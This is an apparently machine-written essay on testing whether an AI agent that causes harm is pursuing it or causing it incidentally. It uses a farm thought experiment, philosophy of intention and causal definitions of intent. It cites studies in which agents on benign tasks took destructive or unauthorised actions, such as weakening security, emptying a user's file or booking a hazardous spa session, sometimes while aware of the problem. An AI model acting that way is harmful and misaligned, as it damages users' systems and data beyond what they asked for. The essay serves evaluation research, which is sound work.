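# Rerouting around a blocked harmful path as evidence that an AI agent pursues the harm

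## The blocked-path test and the question it answers

The blocked-path test checks whether an AI agent that causes harm is pursuing that harm or only causing it while pursuing something else. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that receives a task and chooses and carries out its own actions, such as running commands, sending messages or operating equipment. Such agents sometimes damage something while completing a task, and the damage alone rarely shows why. In the test, someone blocks the path that led to the harm, leaves other paths open and runs the agent again. If the agent reaches the same harm by a different path, that is some evidence that the harm influenced its choice. The strength of that evidence depends on exactly what the tester blocked and what else the agent could have done.

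Suppose an AI agent runs a farm, and the farmer tells it to irrigate the crops. It pumps water from the river. The crops do well, but a neighbour's wetland, fed by the same river, dries out. The neighbour wants to know whether the agent was trying to dry out the wetland. The farmer can produce the pump logs and harvest figures, but these are consistent with at least four explanations.

The agent may want the wetland dry for its own sake, since training can leave a system with preferences that nobody chose. It may want the wetland dry to increase the harvest, in a variant of the story where the wetland's birds eat the crop. It may have no preference about the wetland, which includes the case where it never noticed the wetland. Or it may consider the loss of the wetland bad but accept it, because the crops need water and the river is the cheapest source. The pump could run for exactly the same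 hours in all four cases.

### Pursued and incidental harm

A harm is *pursued* if its occurrence is part of why the agent acts as it does. The agent may pursue it as an end, as in the first explanation, or as a means, as in the variant with the birds. A harm is *incidental* if the agent causes it but its occurrence plays no part in why the agent acts. The last two explanations describe incidental harm. The reluctant agent does take the wetland into account, but only as a reason not to pump.

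Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, illustrate the same distinction with Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob knew it would, but the car's destruction is a side effect because it did nothing for him. Their example of a means is a robot that, to fetch coffee, has to acquire beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it is done. The robot intends all of these steps. Resisting the off switch is the worrying one, and the robot can pursue it without any hostility to people.

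Lawyers define intent more broadly. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) lists requirements for a definition of intent for software. One requirement, which fits the coffee robot example, is that whoever directly intends a result also intends the intermediate results needed to bring it about. But the paper also allows for what Jeremy Bentham called oblique intent, under which a side effect counts as intended if it was extremely likely. By that standard, Bob intended to destroy the car, and a farm agent that foresaw the wetland drying out intended to dry it. "Pursued" is narrower, because an agent can foresee a harm without pursuing it.

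### How the test runs

A *route* is a sequence of actions and their effects that leads to a given outcome. On the farm, the route to the dry wetland began at the river pump. The agent pumped, the river fell, and less water reached the wetland. The agent could also draw water from two other sources. One was a well that the river also fed, so drawing on it would dry the wetland too. The other was a reservoir with no connection to the wetland.

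1. Fix the harm. The tester describes it as an outcome ("the water in the wetland falls below this mark") and leaves the agent's actions out of the description. Had the tester written "the agent pumps from the river", the well could never count as a way to the same harm.
2. Identify the route the agent used. This takes some causal work, since the wetland might have dried out in a drought whatever the agent did.
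3. Close that route. The tester locks the river pump, which then neither waters the crops nor drains the wetland. This is a *route block*: it closes the route for the task as well as for the harm, unlike a harm-only block, which would protect the wetland and let the pumping go on.
4. Leave other routes open, at least one that leads to the harm and one that does not. With only the well left, an agent that means to water the crops has to dry the wetland whether it cares or not.
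5. Run the agent again on the same task, often enough that one chance choice does not decide the matter.
6. Compare its choices with those of an *indifferent agent*, one that chooses among plans by task success and cost alone, whatever harm they do.

An agent that turns to the well is *rerouting*, which means reaching the outcome by a different route after the tester has closed the first. The four explanations predict different behavior at this point.

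| Why the wetland dried out | Kind of harm | What to expect once the river pump is out of use |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wants it dry for its own sake | Pursued, as an end | The well, even at some extra cost |
| The birds eat the crop | Pursued, as a means | The well, as long as the crop saved from the birds covers any extra cost |
| The agent does not care | Incidental | Whichever source is cheaper |
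| The agent dislikes the harm but accepts it | Incidental | The reservoir, unless it costs far more |

The third row is the reason for the comparison in step 6. If the well is the cheaper source, an agent with no interest in the wetland will use it and dry the wetland a second time. Rerouting is therefore weak evidence that an agent pursues the harm unless the base rate of harm (the probability that an indifferent agent's next route would cause the same harm) is low.

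### What turns on the answer

In practice, the distinction matters most for repair. If the harm was incidental, locking the river pump may be enough, provided the reservoir is the next best source, because the agent has no reason to look for another way to dry the wetland. If the agent was pursuing the harm, the lock works only until it finds the well, and if the farmer closes the well too, there may be a drainage ditch it can use. A lasting repair then has to remove the agent's reason for drying the wetland. In the variant with the birds, putting nets over the crop could be enough, since a dry wetland would no longer increase the harvest. If a dry wetland is the agent's end goal, nets won't help, and the farmer has to retrain or replace the agent.

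Blame may also depend on whether the agent intended the harm. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) notes that nobody can predict when an agent will do harm, so investigators have to examine it afterwards. The paper finds it plausible that the makers of agents that harm intentionally should be held to a higher standard than those whose agents harm through negligence or by accident. The law on this is still unsettled, but any such rule needs a way to distinguish intentional harm from the other two.

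Developers already make judgements of this kind about their own systems. The AI company Anthropic found unwanted actions by its model Claude Mythos 5.1 in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and wrote that these actions served the user's task and no independent goal. That is reassuring in one respect, but an agent can pursue a harm while serving the user's task, as the farm agent does when it dries the wetland to get rid of the birds.

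### Harm on benign instructions

The farm example is invented, but the same puzzle is common in tests of computer-use agents. These agents operate a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard or through typed commands. Over the past year or so, several groups have given them harmless instructions and counted how often harm followed.

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, built a system that slightly rewords an ordinary desktop task, runs an agent on it and examines the result. The system repeats this up to ten times, stopping once the agent does damage that nobody asked for. For their main trials they kept only tasks whose original wording had produced no harm in five runs. The system got Claude 4.5 Haiku to cause harm in up to 72.5% of its starting scenarios for operating-system tasks and up to 60.8% for tasks that span several applications.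 These numbers come from a deliberate search for failures, so they do not measure how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

In one case from Jones and colleagues, a user wants an account with limited privileges that can log in remotely, and the agent turns on password login for the whole machine, making the machine easier to attack. They class this as deliberate, rather than a slip such as clicking Delete instead of Save, based on the reasoning the agent writes out as it works, which they call an imperfect proxy. But that classification does not answer the farm question. The agent changed the machine-wide setting on purpose because it had misread the task as requiring it, and nothing suggests that it had any use for the weaker security that resulted. The result of a route block would need careful interpretation here, because if the tester made the configuration file read-only, an agent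 that still misread the task might well look for another place to write the same setting, which would weaken the machine's security again.

A case in *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the variant with the birds. The user asks for a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines, without appending the same content twice if it is run again. The agent's script merges the files and then empties the source file. A second run has nothing to append, which meets the requirement, but the user has lost the contents of a file they never asked to change. The harm looks like a means here because emptying the file is how the script prevents duplication. A tester could write-protect the source file and see whether the agent leaves a harmless marker that the merge is done or deletes the file altogether. Across the benchmark's 150 tasks, frontier agents completed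 95% on average, but only 37% without causing the harm being tested. Chen and colleagues chose the tasks because weaker agents caused harm on them, so again these are not everyday rates.

There is sometimes a record of what an agent knew. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 tasks in which the instruction and every screen are harmless and only the combination is dangerous. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and according to another, she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The booking site always offers a safe alternative. Zhou and colleagues tested 17 configurations of 11 models and scored them from the site's logs. The general-purpose open-weight and flagship models confirmed the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. Proprietary models from Anthropic and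 OpenAI did so in at most 3.6%, though for three of the five configurations the rate was low partly because they also left harmless bookings unfinished.

Many of the agents that went ahead had noticed the problem. In 81% to 87% of the harmful runs by one DeepSeek model, the agent wrote down the conflict before it confirmed the booking. Similarly, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals while, according to analyses of the model's internal workings, it is aware that they are transgressive. Such awareness would count as oblique intent in law, but it does not show that the harm was a reason for acting. Another SEAM result suggests that it was not. When the user's instruction included a single sentence stating the hazard, the same general-purpose models confirmed the harmful booking in only 1.1% to 22.0% of runs. Agents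 that wanted to cause the injury would have had no obvious reason to stop when told about the hazard.

SEAM leaves the harmful booking available throughout, so it is not a blocked-path test. A tester could easily turn it into one by marking the 40 °C session as full and leaving open a second session that is also too hot and a third that is safe, with neither price nor time favoring either one.

Two further studies suggest how widely the question arises. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, wrote 300 desktop tasks with benign instructions and gave each agent three attempts at each. Most agents caused the harm at least once on more than 90% of the tasks, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so on 73%. The rates are lower in office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticketing tasks, and 15.2% of the runs included a change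 that the user had not authorised, whether or not it hurt anyone. Some of those changes did nothing for the task, such as a comment on an internal ticket when the user had only asked for a reply to a customer. A strictly indifferent agent would have skipped the comment, so "it was just doing its job" doesn't quite describe this behaviour. It seems likelier that the agent misjudged how far its job extended than that it had any interest in the ticket.

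Occasionally a path is blocked without anyone designing the block. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 90 tasks, one of which asked for a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition (disk space used as overflow memory), which was impossible on the machine. When the graphical tools failed, agents turned to sensitive terminal commands, which sometimes corrupted the partition table and left the machine unable to start. Rerouting is evidence that an agent pursues a harm only if the blocked route and the new one both lead to that harm. These agents were trying to create the partition, and only the second route led to the damage, so their rerouting is not evidence that they pursued it.

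The two smallest models in that study planned to do something undesirable in 84% and 89% of the tasks but carried it out in only 21% and 18%, which Shayegani and colleagues attribute to limited ability. Similarly, a failure to reroute does not prove that a harm was incidental, because the agent may lack the skill to use another route or may not notice one.

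## Why taking another route has been treated as a sign of a goal

If the farm agent turns to the well after the farmer locks the river pump, and the well is no cheaper than the reservoir, most people would suspect that it wanted the wetland dry. That suspicion follows an old pattern of reasoning. Psychologists in the nineteenth century used it to decide which animals have minds, and philosophers in the twentieth tried to turn it into a definition of having a goal. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

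1. A system brings about an outcome by one route.
2. When something closes that route, the system brings about the same outcome by another, and it does so for other obstacles too.
3. The routes have little in common apart from that outcome.
4. A system that merely responded to whatever was pushing on it would usually end up somewhere else when the obstacles changed.
5. So the best explanation is that something in the system is directed at the outcome. It acts as it does because those actions lead there.

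Inferring a goal from rerouting is an inference to the best explanation, so a better explanation can defeat it. Most objections in the literature offer one. A simple mechanism may get around obstacles without aiming at anything, or the routes may share another outcome, which the system may be pursuing instead of the harm.

### Romeo and the iron filings

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1918, first published in 1890), William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card and never go round it. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way to reach her. The filings follow a fixed path, whether or not it gets them to the magnet. With Romeo, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed", and the path can vary indefinitely.

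James made the same comparison with air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising through a pail of water collect under an upturned jar and stay there, although a short descent would free them. A frog in the same position explores until it swims down and around the rim. It has to move away from the surface before it can reach it. James concluded from such cases that the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means to reach them are the criterion of mind.

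He also reported a harder case, in which an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog and the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologist Eduard Pflüger and the writer George Henry Lewes concluded that the first movement had a purpose. They reasoned that if the acid had simply triggered a movement of the right leg, the stump would have waved uselessly and the left leg would have stayed still.

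James declined to say whether their conclusion followed. In his next chapter he described the frog's defensive movements as almost as regular as those of a jumping jack, and he attributed them to arrangements of cells and fibres in the spinal cord. If the frog switches feet once, it may be trying to get rid of the acid, or its spinal cord may contain two wiping movements, with the second following if the first doesn't stop the sting. The second explanation is close to a *fixed repertoire*, a learned list of responses tried in order without reference to their outcomes, except that the frog's list would be inborn. Adding more obstacles would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a fixed list eventually runs out of responses.

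Edward Tolman made the idea easier to use in a laboratory. In *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932), he called behaviour purposive if the animal keeps trying until it reaches some end and learns to choose the more efficient ways of getting there. An experimenter can observe both the persistence and the learning, for instance by blocking passages in a rat's maze, as Tolman and Charles Honzik did.

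### Plasticity and persistence

Philosophers wanted a definition of goal-directed behaviour that would also cover embryos, organs and machines, so it could not refer to minds. Richard Braithwaite's *Teleological Explanation* (1947) supplied the notion of plasticity, and Ernest Nagel's *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology* (1977) paired it with persistence. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* explains both terms. A system's behaviour is *plastic* with respect to some state if the system can reach that state by alternative paths or from different starting points. It is *persistent* if, within limits, the system adjusts to whatever might keep it from reaching that state.

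The standard example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. The kidneys remove more water when the animal drinks, and the muscles release more when it sweats. Both responses restore the level, and we can explain them without assuming that the kidneys or muscles have beliefs.

Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, defines a thing's goal as a state it has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach. Kodaj's example is a rat in a maze with food at the centre. The rat is plastic because it finds the food from any entrance, and persistent because it takes another passage if someone blocks the first. Under this definition, a rat that reached the food from only one entrance would not have the food as its goal.

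Locking the farm's river pump tests for persistence. To test for plasticity, the farmer could start the agent under different conditions, such as a wet spring or half-full irrigation tanks, and see whether the wetland ends up dry each time.

Nagel thought that having a goal consists in having these behavioural properties. The biologist Ernst Mayr held instead that a process is goal-directed if an inner program guides it. Nagel objected that people judge whether a process has a goal without ever seeing the program. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, replies that this confuses what makes something goal-directed with how people can tell. Watching what a system does may be the usual way to tell, but it is a fallible guide to what happens inside the system. That seems right, and it suits the blocked-path test, in which rerouting is only evidence of pursuit. An agent could pursue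 a harm and never reroute, because nothing ever blocked its path.

*Mechanism and purpose* (2012) gives a reason to think that goals can still help explain an agent's actions when every step can also be explained as computation. On its account, an explanation needs a relation that stays constant as circumstances vary. In a mechanical explanation, the relation holds between a mechanism and its effect, and in an explanation by goals, it holds between a goal and the means to it.

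Suppose someone replumbed the farm so that the reservoir fed the wetland and the well did not. An agent whose goal was to dry out the wetland would now draw on the reservoir. Computation would produce this choice, as it did the earlier one, but the goal shows what the two choices have in common, which might not be obvious from a record of the computations.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues in *Cognitive ethology* that the pattern has to be very general. On his account, an animal has a state as its goal if it reliably takes any action within its physical abilities that would soon bring it to that state. An animal whose goal is to eat, for example, kills when killing would get it food and climbs when climbing would. A single detour is only slight evidence for such a broad generalization. The account is also too strict for anything with more than one goal, since a hungry animal may not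 climb for fruit if there is a leopard in the tree.

### Marbles, pendulums and sorted lists

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and it rolls back if pushed. Bedau points out that the marble is therefore plastic and persistent with respect to lying at the bottom, as a pendulum is with respect to hanging straight down. The same is true of nearly everything else that settles into an equilibrium. If all of these things have goals, having a goal no longer distinguishes one thing from another.

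Nagel tried to exclude pendulums by requiring the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent of one another. Bedau considers five readings of this condition. If it requires two independent forces that restore the system to its state, a steel pendulum hanging above a magnet meets it, since gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. If it requires the restoring forces to be independent of the disturbing ones, it excludes pendulums, but also the kidneys and muscles, because in a healthy animal the correction matches the disturbance.

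Bedau blames these failures on the attempt to define goals without mentioning value. He later explained goals in terms of what is good. Kodaj objects that a process can be directed at something bad or at something of no value, as when a man decides for no reason to count the blades of grass in his garden. This objection matters here because an agent could pursue a harm that benefits nobody, including itself.

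Kodaj also gives a simpler answer to the marble. If someone builds a maze of walls inside the bowl, the marble gets stuck. Gravity still pulls it the right way after a push, but to get past a wall it might first have to roll uphill, which it can't do. A blocked path is an obstacle like the wall, so marbles and pendulums would fail a well-designed blocked-path test, even if they are a problem for definitions of a goal.

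Some very simple programs do better than the marble. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) studied sorting algorithms, which put a list of numbers in order. Normally one routine moves all the numbers, but they had each number follow its own rule. In their version of bubble sort, a number swaps places with a larger left neighbour or a smaller right neighbour. They then damaged some of the numbers, so that these did not move when the rule required it and got in the way of the rest.

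Lists sometimes became less ordered temporarily while being sorted. Because a random process also goes backwards now and then, Zhang and colleagues checked whether lists backtracked more when there were more damaged numbers to get around. Their measure compares the order a list gains after a setback with the order it lost. For bubble sort, it averaged 0.24 with no damaged numbers and 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three, over 100 runs each. For insertion sort it rose from 1.1 to 1.19, and for selection sort there was no clear trend.

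Zhang and colleagues call this rerouting. Yet the rules contained no instruction for dealing with a damaged number, no randomness and no step that checked whether a swap had worked. The effect is modest, especially for insertion sort, and the lists did not always end up sorted. With three immovable damaged numbers, the bubble-sort version finished with an average of 5.37 ordering errors. Even so, the experiment poses a difficulty for the view that only a system with an internal record of its aim can get around an obstacle.

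Zhang and colleagues use "goal" for any target state that a system has some ability to reach despite challenges, and by that standard a sorted list is the goal of these programs. An investigator on the farm needs to know, more specifically, whether drying the wetland was part of why the agent acted. An agent could dry the wetland twice by following a local rule such as "use the nearest source that has water in it". That rule, like the rule for a single number in the list, doesn't refer to the overall result.

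Variety in the routes is the best protection against mistaking a simple rule for a goal. A number in the sorting experiment can only swap places, whereas Bennett's formula covers any action that would reach the goal. Suppose the farmer locks the well as well as the river pump, and the agent digs a drainage ditch through the wetland. The farmer fills in the ditch, and the agent writes to the river authority asking it to lower the water level. No rule about choosing water sources would produce these actions, because neither the ditch nor the letter would water the crops. The goal of drying out the wetland is therefore a much better explanation than it was when the agent had only switched from one pump to another.

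### What an intention does

Many AI agents, unlike kidneys and sorting programs, make plans, at least in the sense that they write down steps and revise them. The philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) gives a more detailed account of what it means for agents that plan to be directed at an outcome, and develops a well-known pair of examples.

Terror Bomber and Strategic Bomber both intend to weaken the enemy by dropping bombs. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because killing the children will terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows that this will also kill the children in the school next door, and after much worry he has decided that destroying the plant is worth it. On Bratman's account, Terror Bomber intends the children's deaths as a means, while Strategic Bomber only expects them. In the terms used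 for the farm, the deaths are a pursued harm for Terror Bomber and an incidental harm for Strategic Bomber.

Both bombers expect the same deaths, so something other than expectation must distinguish them. In his tenth chapter, Bratman looks for the difference in the three roles an intention plays in a person's planning.

Someone who intends an outcome has to work out how to bring it about. Once Terror Bomber has decided to kill the children, he has to work out when the school will be full and what kind of bomb to use. Strategic Bomber has to work out how to hit the plant, but he has no reason to plan the children's deaths. On the farm, once the river pump is locked, an agent that intends the wetland to be dry has to find another way to dry it. An agent that intends only to irrigate has to find more water, and the reservoir is enough for that. An agent's written reasoning may show, if imperfectly,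 which problem it was working on.

An intention also rules out plans that conflict with it. Bratman imagines that each bomber is also considering a troop movement that has its own advantages but would cause the enemy to evacuate the children. Terror Bomber has to reject it, because his raid would then fail to kill them. Strategic Bomber can order it, because he can still destroy the plant if the school is empty. A comparable offer on the farm would be a sluice gate repair that saves electricity and also lets water back into the wetland. Testing this role directly requires adding an attractive option that would undo the harm, whereas a route block removes an option.

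Finally, an intention guides conduct. Terror Bomber will adjust what he does to make sure that the children die. If he learns in mid-flight that they have moved to another school, he will try to take his bombs there, while Strategic Bomber will carry on to the plant. Terror Bomber's change of course is almost exactly the rerouting in the blocked-path test, except that the target has moved instead of a pump being locked. The farm's logs could also contain other signs of this kind of guidance. An agent guided by the state of the wetland would check the water level there, and it might keep pumping after the crops had had enough.

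A blocked path tests whether the agent treats causing the harm as a problem to solve, and whether it adjusts its conduct until the harm occurs. The test relies mostly on the second, because conduct is easier to observe than planning.

Some philosophers doubt that intending a means always involves this kind of pursuit. Bumpus (2000), in *Aiming and Intending*, discusses an argument by Kwong-Loi Shun that a person need not aim at everything they intend to bring about. If Shun is right, an agent could intend a harm as a means and still make no effort to bring it about once its first route was blocked. That would be another reason not to treat a failure to reroute as strong evidence that the agent did not intend the harm, but it would not weaken the evidence when an agent does reroute.

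### What the bombers believe

Di Nucci raises a different objection in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, that the story of the two bombers leaves out what they believe. Di Nucci is mainly criticizing the doctrine of double effect, the moral principle that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm intentionally. But this omission also affects what we can learn from a blocked path.

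Each bomber may or may not believe that killing the children would weaken the enemy, and may or may not believe that destroying the plant would. This gives sixteen combinations for the two bombers. In twelve of them, at least one bomber is following a plan that he does not believe will work. Di Nucci concentrates on two of the remaining four.

In one version of the case, both bombers hold both beliefs. They want the same thing and agree about how to get it, so it is unclear what could make their intentions differ. Considering what each would do if the path were blocked gives at least a partial answer. If the children move and one bomber follows them while the other flies on to the plant, they had different plans, whatever the reason. If they would behave identically however the circumstances changed, it is doubtful that their intentions differed at all.

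In the other version, each bomber believes only in his own method. Di Nucci argues that the story then leaves open whether Strategic Bomber would have bombed the school if he had shared Terror Bomber's beliefs. Two farm agents might differ in the same way. Both want the largest possible harvest, but only one knows that the wetland's birds eat the crop, so only that one has a reason to prefer the well. If the other agent chose the reservoir, the farmer would learn that it was not trying to dry out the wetland at the time, but would have little assurance about what it would do after reading a report on bird damage.

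Di Nucci separates this from another question Bratman discusses, which is what Strategic Bomber would do if he had only Terror Bomber's options. That question matters more for a route block, because a lock on a pump changes what the agent can do but may not change its beliefs about birds and harvests. If Strategic Bomber can't reach the munitions plant and instead bombs a school to terrorise the population, he now intends the children's deaths. It does not follow that he intended any deaths on his earlier raid.

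A careless tester could make the same mistake on the farm. An agent might pump from the river only to irrigate. If the farmer then locks the river pump, the well and the reservoir, the agent might drain the wetland to get rid of the birds, because it has no other way to increase the harvest. It would now be pursuing the harm, but the block would have given it a reason to start. Leaving the reservoir open greatly reduces this risk, since an agent that only wanted water can still get it.

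### More than one outcome at the end of a route

Even a well-run test leaves open which outcome the agent was after. Israel Scheffler's *Thoughts on teleology* (1958) raised two difficulties of this kind for behavioural definitions of goals.

One problem with defining a goal by where behaviour leads is that the object of the goal may be missing. A cat may wait at a mousehole to catch a mouse when there is no mouse inside, so no actual mouse can figure in an account of where its behaviour leads. The usual remedy is to define goals by what the system would do under suitable conditions, as Kodaj does by speaking of a disposition. Testers therefore have reason to count attempts as well as successes. If the farm agent switches on the well to dry a wetland, the attempt is evidence of that goal even if a drought has already dried the wetland or the pump is broken.

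The other difficulty, that of multiple goals, is more serious for the blocked-path test. When one outcome regularly accompanies another, behaviour that persists towards one also persists towards the other. In Kodaj's version, a rat that always defecates after feeding would count as having two goals. Kodaj replies that an experimenter can separate the outcomes by letting the rat feed but preventing it from defecating afterwards, and that if the rat still heads for the food, the food was the goal.

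Okasha discusses some freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. The philosopher Larry Wright thought the function of this behaviour was to keep their oxygen supply steady, while Okasha thinks it is more likely to be avoiding predators. But similar experiments with artificial light indicate that the plankton respond to the light itself. In nature, light and the benefit of following it occur together, so watching the plankton in a lake would not show which of the two guides their movement.

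When Zhang and colleagues mixed numbers that followed different rules in the sorting experiment, those with the same rule tended to cluster together on the way to a sorted list, although nobody had planned this and none of the rules involved clustering. In the mixture of bubble and selection sort, the share of neighbours following the same rule peaked at 0.72, compared with 0.65 when the two labels stood for identical rules. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the clustering happens because one kind of number reaches its place faster than the other. It recurred across repeated runs, which shows that regularity alone reveals little about what a process is directed at.

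On the farm, the river pump and the well both water the crops, lower the river, dry the wetland and, in one variant, drive away the birds. If the agent chooses the well when the reservoir is equally cheap and convenient, the need for water doesn't explain the choice, because the reservoir would have met it. The other three outcomes could still explain it. To test whether the birds are the reason, the farmer could put nets over the crop, so that the birds no longer affect the harvest, and see whether the agent still prefers the well. Or the farmer could use a harm-only block, piping water into the wetland from elsewhere so that pumping still lowers the river but doesn't dry the wetland.

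For the same purpose, Bennett had proposed asking essentially whether the two bombers would have been less likely to fly the raid if they had believed that nobody would be killed. Bumpus notes that Bennett later gave this up as a definition of intending something as a means, but still considered the question the best hope of telling the bombers apart.

Some outcomes are harder to separate. Kodaj considers the objection that a rat's heart always beats while it eats, and that the food always exerts a slight gravitational pull on it. The reply is that these background conditions hold whatever the rat does, so they can be ignored. This reply helps less when the accompanying outcome is a harm that depends on the agent's action. For example, the script from Chen and colleagues' benchmark prevents duplication by emptying the user's source file. Emptying the file and losing its contents look like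 one event, but a tester can separate them by keeping a hidden backup. If the agent still empties the file after being told that the contents are safe elsewhere, it was probably using the empty file, and it had no evident use for the user's loss.

A detour around a block is therefore evidence that an agent is aiming at something both routes lead to, and the evidence is stronger when the routes are more varied. Showing that the agent is aiming at the harm takes further interventions that separate the harm from whatever else the routes have in common.

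## Blocking a harm compared with guaranteeing it

One way to separate a harm from the other results of an action is a *guarantee test*, which makes the harm certain whatever the agent does, to see whether the agent then changes its behaviour. Suppose the wetland will dry out whichever water source the farm agent uses. An agent that pumped from the river to dry out the wetland no longer has that reason to pump, while an agent that pumped only for the water still has all its reasons.

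Ward and colleagues define intention in terms of guaranteed outcomes. Their definition is relevant to the blocked-path test because blocking a harm and guaranteeing it both stop the harm from depending on the action, but in opposite ways. An agent that pursues the harm should respond to them differently.

### The farm as a causal model

The definition uses a structural causal influence model, a kind of diagram that *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail. A decision variable stands for what the agent chooses, utility variables measure how well things turn out by the agent's standards, and chance variables cover everything else that matters. An arrow into the decision shows what the agent knows when it chooses, and any other arrow stands for a direct effect. Every variable except the decision has a rule that sets its value, based on the variables pointing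 to it and on background factors such as the weather. The agent supplies the rule for the decision, which is called its *policy*.

Everitt and colleagues use the example of a system that recommends posts and whose utility is the number of clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect the number of clicks. The diagram therefore contains a path from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks, and the designers worry that the system will use it.

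On the farm, the agent decides which water source to use, and that decision affects the cost, the water that reaches the crops and the level of the wetland. For an agent that wants the wetland dry for its own sake, an arrow runs directly from the wetland to utility. In the variant with the birds, one arrow runs from the wetland to the harvest and another from the harvest to utility. For an indifferent agent, no arrow leads from the wetland to anything the agent values. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility, so the indifferent agent cannot intend for the wetland to be dry.

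The farmer can't look up the agent's diagram, but can experiment by intervening and watching how the agent's choices respond. An *intervention* replaces the rule for a variable with a new one, as a lock on the pump does.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when the effects of its actions changed. A rock that happens to fit a pipe will block the flow, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who runs his sprinkler to keep the grass green and would probably run it less if his grass needed less water. Kenton and colleagues suggest using such adaptation to distinguish influence that a system directs at a variable from incidental influence.

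But the agent has to be able to learn of the change. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will operate it as before. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards, the same way, because the learned policy usually stays fixed after training. Testing how an agent responds to a change is easier when the agent is built on a language model, because a tester can describe the change in the prompt.

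### When an agent intends an outcome

In its simplest form, the definition by Ward and colleagues compares the action an agent took with another it could have taken. The agent intended to cause an outcome if the other action would be just as good for the agent once it was also guaranteed to cause that outcome.

Bob's garage fire also destroyed Alice's car. Suppose the insurance payment is worth 100 to him and the garage 60, so the fire leaves him 40 better off than doing nothing. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100 and he would have no reason to start a fire, so he intended to get the payment. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still prefer the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

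The general version replaces actions with policies and uses expected utility, which is the average of the utilities that could result, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that followed policy π intended the outcomes in a set Y if, for some alternative policy π′,

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed at the values it would have under π).

The left side is what the agent expected from the policy it followed. The right side is what it would have expected from an alternative policy if that policy had come with the same outcomes. Both sides use the agent's own beliefs about what causes what. The alternative comes from a reference set of policies, and the choice of set can affect the answer.

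With the inequality alone, too many outcomes would count as intended. If Bob were sure of both the payment and the destruction of the car, he would again have no reason to start a fire, so the pair satisfies the inequality. Ward and colleagues therefore require Y to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set within it satisfies the inequality. The payment alone satisfies it, so the pair is not minimal and the destruction of the car doesn't count as intended.

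They allow sets of outcomes because people often act for several reasons at once. In their example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, which she doesn't care about. Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so giving leaves her 7 better off. If she were guaranteed one benefit whether or not she gave, keeping the money would be worth 4, and she would still give. If she were guaranteed two, keeping it would be worth 8, and she would stop. She intended all three benefits because each belongs to a minimal pair that, if guaranteed, would stop her giving. The mailing list belongs to no such pair. A tester who guaranteed one benefit at a time would have seen no change in her behaviour and might have concluded that she intended none of them.

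The definition also accounts for luck. Ward and colleagues describe a spy who signals to enemy submarines to lead them into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and the submarine happens to choose the minefield anyway, the spy did not intentionally cause that outcome, because it would have happened whatever he signalled. They therefore apply the definition separately to each way the background factors could turn out. On the farm, an agent could intentionally dry out the wetland in a wet year, but not in a drought that would have dried it anyway.

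Researchers have not agreed on this or any other formal definition of intention, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes reaching a consensus as an open problem. But this definition is still used. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), for instance, uses it to exclude accidental misleading from its definition of deception.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

A tester usually doesn't know an agent's utilities or beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour alone. They represent the agent as a function that takes an intervention and returns the policy the agent would follow under it. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if its policy changes when the outcome is fixed at the value its original policy would have produced. The same minimality condition applies.

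They prove that the two versions agree under two assumptions. The first is that the agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning that under every intervention it follows a policy with the highest possible expected utility. The second is that the agent chooses its original policy over the alternative only if the original gives it strictly higher expected utility.

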